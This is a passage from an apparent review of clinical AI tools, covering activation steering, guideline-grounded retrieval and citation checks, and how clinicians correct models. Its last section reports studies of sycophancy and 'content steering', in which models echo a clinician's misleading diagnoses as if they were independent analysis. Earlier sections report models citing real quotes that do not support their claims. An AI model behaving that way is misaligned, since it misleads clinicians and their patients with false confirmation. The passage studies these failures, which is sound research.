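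Results on hospital records are much less consistent. MedGemma 4B gained almost eight points on the question sets but lost ten on the records. Ren and colleagues suspect that training data drawn from exams and synthetic cases don't reflect the complexity of real records. The base model matters too, since the HuatuoGPT-o1 method added nine points to a weak Llama model but less than one to a stronger Qwen model.

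Large general models lead both comparisons. On the hospital records, GPT-5 scored 0.641 and the best small medical model scored 0.433. The models differ so much in size that this gap doesn't show whether medical training helps. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* includes the same caution about its own finding that most medical models failed to beat several general ones. In practice, though, a hospital may well be choosing between a small model it can fine-tune and a large one it can't, and the large one will often give better answers.

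None of these scores measures controllability. A model can answer more exam questions correctly and still be no easier for a doctor to direct.

### Cues and internal steering

In *Towards Conditioning Clinical Text Generation for User Control*, Koraş, Bahnan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to make it easier to direct, using 109,168 hospital discharge summaries. A larger model split two sections of each summary into short blocks and gave each block a heading and a question that the block answers. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B to write each block's heading first, then the question, then the text. Software can pause the model after each element, so a doctor could change the heading "Antibiotics" to "Why we stopped antibiotics" before the model writes the paragraph. The researchers also trained versions that follow written instructions on style and structure.

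The researchers scored the results on eight automatic measures of how well the text matched the original. The average was 0.363 without cues, 0.403 with topic cues, and 0.445 with topic cues and writing instructions. But a language model stood in for the clinician, and it wrote the instructions after reading the text that Llama 3 had to reproduce. The stand-in was told not to quote from that text or reveal details about the patient, but a closer match to the original is still hardly surprising.

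One final-year medical student wrote 200 sets of instructions for 100 summaries. The model followed these nearly as well as machine-written instructions, scoring 0.403 against 0.415, compared with 0.365 when it had no instructions. The student needed 95 hours, or almost half an hour per set. Koraş and colleagues expect hospitals to write instructions once for each type of document, which would spread that time over many documents, but their evaluation used a separate set for every text. They did not study clinicians using the interactive version.

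Internal steering changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it writes, without changing the weights or the prompt. At each step, a layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry, or feature, corresponds to something recognisable, such as a stock phrase for a normal chest.

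Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, applied this to three models that write chest X-ray reports. They switched off about 500 candidate features per layer, one at a time, and counted the errors in the reports that resulted. If errors fell, they put the feature on a list to suppress, and if errors rose, on a list to boost. When the model writes a new report, software sets the first group to zero and doubles the second, which turns z into z′. It then changes the layer's output to

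h′ = h + α[decode(z′) − decode(z)]

where "decode" converts the long list back into a short one and α sets the strength. Using only the difference keeps the autoencoder's own copying errors out of the report.

On 3,314 test images, the main model's GREEN score rose by one point, to 28.8. GREEN is an automatic grader that compares each report with the radiologist's original. The steered reports missed 654 fewer findings but contained 1,112 more false ones, or about one extra for every three reports. Total errors rose by 635.

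The score could improve while errors increased because GREEN is the number of correctly reported findings divided by the total of correct findings and errors. A report with two correct findings and four errors scores 2/6, or 33%. If steering recovers one missed finding and adds two false ones, the report has three correct findings and five errors, so it scores 3/8, or 38%. A radiologist who checks every report against the image might accept that trade-off, but a family doctor who receives only the text would have no way to remove the false findings.

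Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute part of the increase to repeated stock phrases, and note that a hospital could lower α to get fewer false findings. On a second collection of X-rays, the same settings reduced total errors by 713, so the side effects depend on the images. All of these results come from automatic measures, and no radiologist judged the steered reports.

Steering has done worse at correcting decisions. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 cases that physicians had judged, 144 of them hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. The most successful of four steering methods, which pushed those activations towards the pattern typical of detected hazards, corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4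 of the 65 correct detections. Steering a second model through named medical concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, no better than changing concepts at random. Steering through sparse autoencoder features changed none of the decisions on hazardous cases.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) suggests why an internal signal can reveal an error without providing a clean way to correct it. Liu tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 medical exam questions, targeting cases where a model usually finds the right answer but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong one. None helped. The internal pattern that marks these failures overlaps by 88% with a general pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

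Steering may work better for narrower aims. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested whether two models would stick to a fact in a patient's record while a user insisted on a wrong one. Steering made the models hold out longer far more often than it made them give in sooner. But models also need to yield when a clinician is right, and the test didn't measure whether the steered models still would because it included only mistaken users.

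*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on general language models and found that side effects also tend to grow with steering strength. Methods that learn their adjustments through training generally offered better trade-offs than those that don't.

*Evi-Steer* (Koleilat, Rivaz and Xiao, 2026) adapts BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to written labels, by training small additions to its internal numbers. These additions equal 0.11% of the model's parameters and shrink where the evidence from image and text is weak. With 16 labelled images per class, average accuracy over nine datasets rose from 43.8% to 81.2%, compared with 74.8% for a LoRA method of similar size. A single hospital department could collect training sets this small, but the control still belongs to whoever does the training. No clinician took part in the experiments, and a radiologist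 who disagreed with a label would have nothing to adjust.

### Clicking on the error

Image segmentation gives clinicians much more direct control. A segmentation model outlines an organ or tumour on a scan. In interactive versions, such as those based on Meta's 2023 Segment Anything model, a radiologist can correct the outline by clicking on the image. If the outline of a tumour wrongly includes a blood vessel, the radiologist clicks on the vessel to exclude it. They can also click on a missed part of the tumour to add it. The model takes the clicks as extra input and immediately redraws the outline.

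Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels, and the first outline covers 900 of them plus 200 pixels of vessel. The usual measure is the Dice score, twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, which here is 2 × 900/(1,000 + 1,100) = 0.86. A click removes the vessel but also 50 pixels of tumour, and the score still rises to 2 × 850/(1,000 + 850) = 0.92. As with the X-ray reports, the score improves despite a new error, but here the radiologist can see the lost strip of tumour on the screen and click again.

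Correcting an outline by clicking has limits. Many scans are stacks of slices, and a click on one slice can move the outline on others that are not on display. Some tumours have no clear edge to guide the correction. A click also corrects only one outline and does not change the model's weights, so the next patient's scan may need the same correction.

The contrast suggests that a clinician has real control over an output when she can see an error, correct it, and see that nothing else changed. Fine-tuning does not give her this control at the point of care, because she sees one answer from the altered model and has no earlier answer to compare it with. Steered X-ray reports do not either, because she cannot tell a false finding from a true one without looking at the image. The editable headings that Koraş and colleagues propose come closer, because she can read and change a heading without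 altering the text she has already approved. But everything the model writes after her edit is new, and she may not notice a topic that never got a heading.

A hospital can apply the test on a larger scale by running a fixed set of cases before and after any change to the model, then counting the answers that the change corrected and those it made wrong. It needs both counts because a net improvement can include new errors. In Basu and colleagues' best result, steering produced a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but the model missed four that it had caught before.

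Written advice is easy to edit but hard to check. If a tool suggests the wrong dose of amoxicillin for the two-year-old with the painful ear, the doctor can correct it in a second. But a wrong dose looks just like a right one on the screen, so to notice the error she has to know the correct dose already or have a reliable source beside the answer.

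## Guideline grounding: retrieving, citing and applying clinical guidelines

A clinical practice guideline can be a reliable source for a model's answers. Expert panels write guidelines after reviewing the evidence on a condition, and they usually grade each recommendation by its strength. Guideline grounding means making a model answer from the guideline text and not only from what it learned in training. This suits hospitals because they can replace a document far more easily than retrain a model.

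People use the word "grounded" for four different things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Available:** the model had access to the guideline when it answered.
- **Cited:** the answer refers to the guideline.
- **Supported:** the cited passage backs everything in the sentence that cites it.
- **Applicable:** the recommendation fits this patient.

Suppose the tool advises the family doctor to wait two days before giving the two-year-old an antibiotic, and cites the national guideline on ear infections. If the cited passage is about painkillers, it doesn't support the advice. A passage that recommends waiting for otherwise healthy children may support it, but the advice may still not apply to this child, because she takes a drug that weakens her immune system.

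Software can check the three weaker properties by comparing texts. Whether a recommendation is applicable also depends on the child, and applicability determines whether she gets the right treatment. Advice can fit a patient without citing anything, so an ungrounded answer is harder to check but not necessarily wrong.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Most grounded tools rely on retrieval from a document store, known in full as retrieval-augmented generation. It has four steps.

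The software first splits each guideline into passages. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) split a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer into passages of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 64 tokens. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate a recommendation from its exception. It doesn't help if the exception appears several pages later or in a flowchart that the software can't read.

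Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the doctor's question. The software then searches for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's list, p is the passage's, and the result is 1 when both point in the same direction. In a two-number example, a question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 with a passage at (4, 3) and of 0 with one at (4, −3). Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more.

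A passage can be similar to a question without being relevant to it. "Give amoxicillin" and "do not give amoxicillin" share nearly all their words, so a search may rank them almost equally. A high similarity score also doesn't prove that the search found the right text, because each embedding model has its own scale. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding models on guideline questions. The model with the higher average similarity between the question and the top-ranked passage (0.76, against 0.65 for another model) found passages that contained fewer of the words in the reference answers (65%, against 84%).

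In the last step, the software adds the best passages to the prompt and the model writes its answer. The model may miss the relevant passage, use an irrelevant one, or add something from its training data.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check these steps separately. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The document store mixed guidelines with research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia. The search returned 16 passages per question, of which only 22% were relevant on average, and for 31% of questions none were. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, but it cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones (2.6 against 1.8 per question). The share of its answers free of factual errors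 fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it.

Vollmer and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they asked five models 50 questions about the mouth cancer guideline, with and without retrieval. The search put the right text among its top five passages 92% of the time. An automated judge found hallucinated content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The weaker models gained most, while the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were small or not statistically significant.

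The two studies set different tasks. Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the guideline, so the answer was always in the store. Of the 50 questions, 39 asked for a fact or the grade of a recommendation, and only five described a patient. They took the correct answers from the 2021 edition, so a model could lose marks for giving newer advice. Their result is good evidence that retrieval helps a model find answers in a document known to contain them. Kim and colleagues tested a harder case, where the store is large and mixed and may not contain the answer.

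Newer models may cope better with irrelevant passages than GPT-4o did. Better searching also helps. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search query, Llama's accuracy on one set of exam questions rose from 53% without retrieval to 65%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on the same set but did not improve on three sets where it already scored well. For a hospital, the simplest precaution is probably to limit the document store to a small set of guidelines that its clinicians use.

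### Whether citations support the claims

Nonexistent references, once the most notorious fault of language models, are now a small part of the problem. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers prompted models to cite papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, for 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Of the 577 references Claude Opus 4.6 gave, about 6% did not exist, 79% were real papers on unrelated subjects, and only 15% were clinically relevant. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would have accepted most of the bad ones.

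*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, reports less extreme results. Of 3,342 real citations from DeepSeek-V4, 41% supported the claim, 46% supported part of it and 13% pointed to the wrong paper. The AI judges read only titles and abstracts, so they will have missed support that appeared only in the body of a paper.

Guidelines should be easier to cite than the whole research literature, since there are few of them and they consist largely of explicit recommendations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave each model the relevant sections and told it to attach a word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. Software checked that each quote was in the guideline, and an AI judge then decided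 whether the quote alone supported the whole claim.

| Model | Claims with a word-for-word quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Claims fully supported by their quotes or by other text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
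| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the unsupported material was added detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week. That detail may well be correct, but a doctor would have to open the guideline to check.

Overstating the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must", was a less common fault, accounting for 40 of Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. It matters because the verb can indicate the recommendation's formal grade. In the German guideline that Vollmer and colleagues used, "shall" marks a strong recommendation, "should" a moderate one and "may" an open one.

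The last column of the table is the most encouraging, because it suggests that the stronger models mostly wrote from the guideline but quoted too little of it. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotes supporting every point of a claim, most models improved. The judge was fairly reliable. On a sample of 70 claims, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Real questions would probably be harder, though, because the researchers had a model write the test questions from sections of the guidelines.

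The audit measured how easily a reader can verify an answer, not whether the answer is correct. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a fully supported claim can rest on outdated guidance. Opus 5 put a genuine quote beside nearly every claim, but for about six claims in ten the quote did not fully support the claim. A busy doctor could easily miss that gap, more easily than a missing citation.

### Printing the guideline instead of rewriting it

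These gaps appear when a model puts a guideline into its own words. Ive and colleagues therefore had models select guideline text instead of rewriting it, and compared four ways of doing so:

- **Line selection:** software numbers the lines of the guideline, the model returns only line numbers, and the software prints those lines.
- **Copying:** the model copies out the relevant sentences itself.
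- **Safety extraction:** the model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, labelling each as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.
- **Drafting first:** the model answers from memory in the role of a junior doctor, and a second step picks guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft.

Line selection is the only one that guarantees word-for-word text, because in the others the model still produces the words and could change one.

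The documents came from three sources. University College London Hospitals supplied short protocols for acute care, and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust supplied longer ones, mostly on complications of cancer. The third set was national guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Clinicians wrote the questions for the two local sets, while a model generated the questions on the NICE guidelines and experts reviewed them.

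The main measure was term recall, the share of medical terms in the reference answer that also appear in the output. The results below are for the open model GPT-OSS-120B on the two local sets and for GPT-5 mini on NICE.

| | London | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 96 | 50 | 500 |
| Average guideline length, in words | 746 | 3,153 | 5,224 |
| Term recall: line selection | 95% | 55% | 94% |
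| Term recall: copying | 85% | 52% | 92% |
| Term recall: safety extraction | 82% | 50% | 96% |
| Term recall: drafting first | 88% | 62% | 97% |

Line selection did best on the short protocols, and drafting first did best on the longer documents. Ive and colleagues suggest that a draft helps the model find the right sentences in a long text. The Somerset scores are low probably because clinicians wrote those reference answers in their own words, whereas the London answers were lines taken from the guidelines.

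The comparison isn't entirely fair to copying. The prompt for line selection told the model to choose as many relevant lines as possible and include any it was unsure about, while the prompts for copying and safety extraction asked for as little text as possible. On the London questions, line selection produced 109 words on average and copying 45. Some of line selection's advantage in recall may come from the instruction to include more rather than from the line numbers.

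Three of the researchers, all clinicians, also rated the London answers. They found no major omissions with line selection and minor ones in 8% of answers, though 29% contained material not needed to answer the question. Safety extraction had major omissions in 17% of answers. When asked how to treat pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), it left out the drug that protects the stomach during treatment and the follow-up with a cardiologist. Line selection is clearly safer, but finding no major omissions in 96 answers is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

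Printing the original text rules out invented text, but the model can still choose the wrong passage. In SafeLLM, the model first chooses exactly one guideline and is prompted to take the closest match if none fits. A question that no guideline covers will therefore get authentic text about something else. The model can also drop a condition. Lines in the London documents average about ten words, so a sentence can run over several lines, and the model could select "give the full dose" but not "unless kidney function is poor". The study did not cover tables or flowcharts, and one answer about discharging patients with kidney stones lacked the criterion on the stone's size and position, which was in a table.

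Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than inventions. She can catch an invented sentence by searching the guideline for it, but if the tool drops an exception, everything on the screen still comes from the guideline. She will notice the gap only if she already knows the exception or reads the guideline itself.

### Recognising a recommendation and applying it

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPGBench, built to measure whether a model would make the right recommendation to a patient who hasn't asked about a guideline. The tests described above don't show this. The team collected 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025, from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, a model wrote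 a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

In the detection task, the tested model reads the whole conversation and must identify the recommendation and its source guideline. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician gives the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. An AI judge decides whether that reply is consistent with the guideline. Tan and colleagues also picked out 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days.

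| Model | Type | Recommendation detected | Title named | Adherence | Adherence, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Medical | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | General | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | General | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
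| Qwen3 4B | General | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Medical | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing guidelines and being able to apply them. This interpretation is only partly convincing, because the conversation in the detection task already contains the recommendation, so a model can do well by reading carefully. Llama 3 8B and GPT-5 have almost identical detection scores, yet GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many recommendations. Adherence better indicates what a doctor would get from each model.

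Without documents to consult, even GPT-5 could name the title of the source guideline for fewer than one in three recommendations, so a tool needs retrieval to cite guidelines.

Medical training made no consistent difference. Baichuan-M2 followed slightly more recommendations than Qwen3 32B, a general model of the same size, but detected fewer. HuatuoGPT-o1 7B did better than Llama 3 8B but worse than Qwen3 4B, which is smaller than both. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of medical training, because both medical models derive from the older Qwen 2.5 series, which the benchmark did not include.

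The adherence scores are best read as a ranking. Each conversation has one target recommendation, so a model may fail for asking a sensible question first or for giving different but sound advice. It could also follow the wrong country's guideline if the conversation doesn't reveal the country. Other errors raise the scores, as when the judge accepted a general mention of immunotherapy as following a recommendation for the specific drug tebentafusp. Clinicians who checked a sample of the conversations rated nearly all suitable for the test, but gave only 44% full marks for being clinically reasonable throughout.

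The results are also old, since all eight models came out between April 2024 and August 2025. Developers have released several generations since, including the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 that Zhang and colleagues tested. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), who work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, report much better results for models from the same period, including GPT-5, in a different test published in March 2026, *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. Average scores for guideline conformance were at least 0.97 out of 1. Their graders scored each answer on seven general qualities, whereas CPGBench checks for one particular action. A generally sensible answer could pass their test but fail CPGBench by omitting an action the patient may need.

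Tan and colleagues also looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed guidelines published after its release. Often the new edition had kept an old recommendation. What a model learned in training may therefore be adequate for most of a new guideline but wrong on the points that have changed, which are also the points a doctor is most likely to look up.

### When guidelines conflict

The benchmark leaves out the hardest cases because it builds each conversation around a patient to whom one recommendation applies. A harder case would be a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. An anticoagulant would lower her risk of stroke but raise her risk of bleeding. She also has chronic kidney disease, which slows the removal of some anticoagulants from the blood, and she had a serious bleed from a stomach ulcer two years ago. Her doctor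 asks a grounded tool whether to start an anticoagulant and at what dose.

Suppose the heart guideline recommends an anticoagulant for anyone with the patient's risk of stroke, with closer monitoring if they have bled before. The kidney guideline recommends deciding case by case, because the trials included few patients with kidney function as poor as hers. The hospital's own 2020 protocol has a dose table that the national guideline has since replaced.

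SafeLLM would choose one of these documents. Ive and colleagues defend that design by arguing that questions on an acute ward usually concern one main problem, and that a guideline normally has a section for patients with conditions such as kidney disease. The design is reasonable for a question about a dangerously high potassium level, but for this woman, the tool might print the heart guideline accurately without mentioning that the kidney guideline exists.

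A tool using ordinary retrieval might find all three documents and combine them badly. If the model writes "Start an anticoagulant at the reduced dose", the heart guideline supports the first half of the sentence and the 2020 protocol supports the second. The advice is available, cited and supported, but the dose is out of date. Cosine similarity ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, regardless of their date or authority. The hospital can fix part of this by labelling every document with its date and status and removing withdrawn versions from the store. For the remaining conflict, the tool should show the two recommendations separately, along with the facts about the patient on which they differ.

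Neither guideline can settle the matter alone, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that among 100 patients like those in the heart trials, an anticoagulant prevents four strokes a year and causes two major bleeds. Among 100 patients with this woman's kidneys and history, it prevents four strokes but causes five bleeds. Treatment is still worthwhile for her if she considers a stroke twice as bad as a bleed, since preventing four strokes then outweighs causing five bleeds, but not if she considers them equally bad. The heart guideline can therefore be right for most patients but wrong for her, depending partly on how she weighs strokes against bleeds.

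Departing from a guideline is justified when the patient differs from the people it was written for in a way that changes the balance of benefit and harm. It can also be justified when newer evidence has superseded the guideline, when the recommended treatment isn't available, or when a patient who understands the risks prefers something else. The grade of the recommendation matters too, since a doctor needs a much better reason to depart from "shall" than from "may". If a tool changes "may" to "must" when restating a recommendation, it makes a reasonable choice look like a violation.

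The argument against departing from guidelines is that doctors do it too often for poor reasons. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that a more appropriate alternative existed for up to 30% of the scans ordered in emergency departments, and a study in which fewer than 1% of physicians turned first to the American College of Radiology's criteria when ordering a scan. Guidelines exist largely because unaided judgement varies so much. The sensible default is therefore to follow the guideline and, when departing from it, to record a reason that a colleague could check, such as the patient's kidney function being below the range in the trials, rather than a habit of not prescribing the drug.

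Somebody also has to decide which guideline the tool uses. Leaving the choice to the developer can work well, as when the makers of AI Consult put Kenyan guidelines into its prompt. But a vendor serving hundreds of hospitals can't know which drugs each one stocks, and it isn't responsible for their patients' care.

The hospital is better placed to set the default, because its protocols contain details that no national guideline can, such as whom to call at night for an urgent procedure. But hospital protocols can go out of date, as in the example, so each should have a named clinician responsible for it and an expiry date after which the tool switches to the national version. The treating doctor should be able to see which guideline the tool used and consult another. The patient should decide how to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed.

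### What clinicians do with guideline-grounded advice

Few studies have compared clinicians' decisions with and without a guideline-grounded tool. In the clearest example, a trial by Yao and colleagues, 23 senior medical students and seven emergency medicine residents chose scans for 50 simulated patients. Each participant saw the tool's recommendation for a random half of the cases. The tool's language model only matched the patient to one of the 224 topics in the radiology criteria, and ordinary software then looked up the recommended scan. In separate tests on five sets of cases, this worked better than asking the model to name a scan directly.

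Participants chose scans more accurately with the tool, as judged by the radiology criteria. This is evidence that grounding can improve decisions, but participants could have improved by following a good tool more often, as with interface B in the earlier worked example, rather than by judging better when to follow it. Most participants were students, and the study involved no real patients.

The tool's advice can also be grounded in a guideline yet not apply to the patient. The criteria for a suspected clot in the lung distinguish four kinds of patient. Yao and colleagues needed a single answer for each topic, so they kept only the version for patients who are very likely to have a clot, which recommends a scan. The same criteria recommend no scan when a clot is less likely and a blood test is negative, but the tool would still suggest one. If the trial's answer key used the same simplified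 table, participants would have lost a mark for correctly rejecting that suggestion.

Other studies address the question only indirectly. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* (Tung, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared grounded models with junior clinicians, but didn't test how they perform together. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists rated ChatGPT and UroBot, a chatbot that shows the guideline text behind each reference, on ten cancer cases. UroBot scored 73% for correctness and 84% for how easily the urologists could verify its sources, compared with 50% and 35% for ChatGPT. The urologists also preferred UroBot when asked about trust, but they were rating answers, not deciding on treatment.

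Such ratings may partly reflect how well-sourced an answer looks. Zhang and colleagues cite research on AI search engines which found that readers often take the presence of a citation as proof. Vollmer and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting all citations before three experts scored the answers, but the experts still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time which answers came from a model with the guideline. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on the experts' scores to show the effect of retrieval, so they relied mainly on automated measures.

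The blinded evaluation by Feng and colleagues raises the same doubt. Physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence with those from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 39 percentage points. But in this main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they may have judged source quality by the trials and guidelines mentioned in the text, or by its tone. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed on verifiability barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.09).

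A trial could test whether clinicians read the cited sources or only see that they are there. It could record whether clinicians open each source, and attach some genuine quotes to claims the quotes don't support. If clinicians accept those claims as readily as the supported ones, the citations are raising their trust without helping them check the advice.

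## Correcting the model in conversation

A doctor who doubts the model's advice can tell it why and ask it to reconsider. Suppose the model advises waiting two days before giving a two-year-old an antibiotic, and she replies that the child needs one now because both ears look infected. The model should change its answer only if she is right.

Corrigibility, in its clinical sense, is the share of initially wrong model answers that become right after a clinician argues for the right one. (Elsewhere in AI research, the word usually means that a system doesn't resist being corrected or switched off.) Resilience is the share of initially right answers that stay right after a clinician argues for a wrong one. A model that always switches to the clinician's answer has a corrigibility of 100% and a resilience of 0%, and one that never changes its answer has the reverse.

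A clinician can also change the output without arguing with the model. In content steering, the model incorporates her diagnoses or plans into output presented as its own analysis. For example, if a doctor mentions in her question that she is considering amoxicillin, the tool might return a supposedly independent plan that starts with amoxicillin.

Content steering is related to sycophancy, which *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes as a tendency to favour agreement with the user over accuracy. Sycophancy is easier for a doctor to notice and discount, because she can see that the model is agreeing with her. In content steering, her own idea is presented as the model's analysis, so it looks like a second opinion.

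As a hypothetical example, suppose a model working alone lists a certain diagnosis in 80% of the cases where it is correct and 20% of those where it is not. Seeing the diagnosis on the model's list then multiplies the odds that it is correct by four. Now suppose the doctor names the diagnosis first, and the model then lists it in 95% of the cases where it is correct and 90% of those where it is not. Seeing it on the list now multiplies the odds by only about 1.06 (95/90). The list looks the same to the doctor in both cases, so she may well become more confident even though the model's agreement gives her almost no new evidence.

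### How a clinician's notes change the model's analysis

Researchers at Stanford University and Microsoft measured content steering, corrigibility and resilience in a 2026 preprint. They used 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of difficult real cases. Each model read the patient description and returned a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses, along with recommended next steps.

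The team tested 21 variants of eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the variants differ only in how much the model reasons before it answers. Every variant handled each case 20 times in each of three conditions:

- **Alone:** the model saw only the case.
- **Expert clinician:** it also saw a clinician's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the next steps that led there. Both came from the journal's published discussion.
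- **Misleading clinician:** the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with three to six that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly order.

Although the prompt told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, their answers still moved towards hers. The share of runs in which a model listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Only the increases count as steering, since a competent model and a competent doctor will often suggest the same diagnoses and next steps without any influence.

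Expert input raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, with a gain for all 21 variants. Misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 14 variants. Individual models differed a great deal:

| Model | Correct diagnosis listed: alone | With expert input | With misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
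| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

The 20.4-point gain comes partly from copying. The correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could score by repeating the list. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. GPT-4o's results look mostly like copying, because it listed the correct diagnosis in 92% of runs when the clinician had listed it and 27% when she had not, compared with 57% when it worked alone. A doctor who had missed the diagnosis would therefore have got more help from GPT-4o without sharing her thoughts.

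GPT-4o and Llama also account for much of the average harm. Without them, the mean fall would be about 3.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning shows no fall.

The harm may be larger for new patients, though. The preprint's text states that no model did significantly better on cases published before its training data ended, but its supplementary table shows that all four variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in the misleading condition. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.8% of runs on the older cases and 58.5% on the newer ones. Misleading input lowered that rate by 7.5 points on the newer cases, compared with 3.2 points on all cases. The training data may have included some of the older cases, which might have protected the model from the clinician's mistake, but it would not include a doctor's new patients.

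The researchers also gave GPT-4o 92 answers that 28 real clinicians had written for six other cases in an earlier trial. Twenty-five of the answers, spread across five cases, lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. When given these flawed answers, GPT-4o still listed the correct diagnosis every time in three of the cases. The rate at which it did so fell from 100% to 77.5% in the fourth case and from 90.0% to 2.2% in the fifth. The model can therefore be unaffected by a clinician's omission in one case and repeat it almost every time in another, and the clinician cannot know in advance which will happen.

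Models may be more likely to give in to a mistaken idea when it is part of the opening question than when the user raises it later. This happened with false medical claims in SycEval, a benchmark that *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites.

### Harmful plans in the model's recommendations

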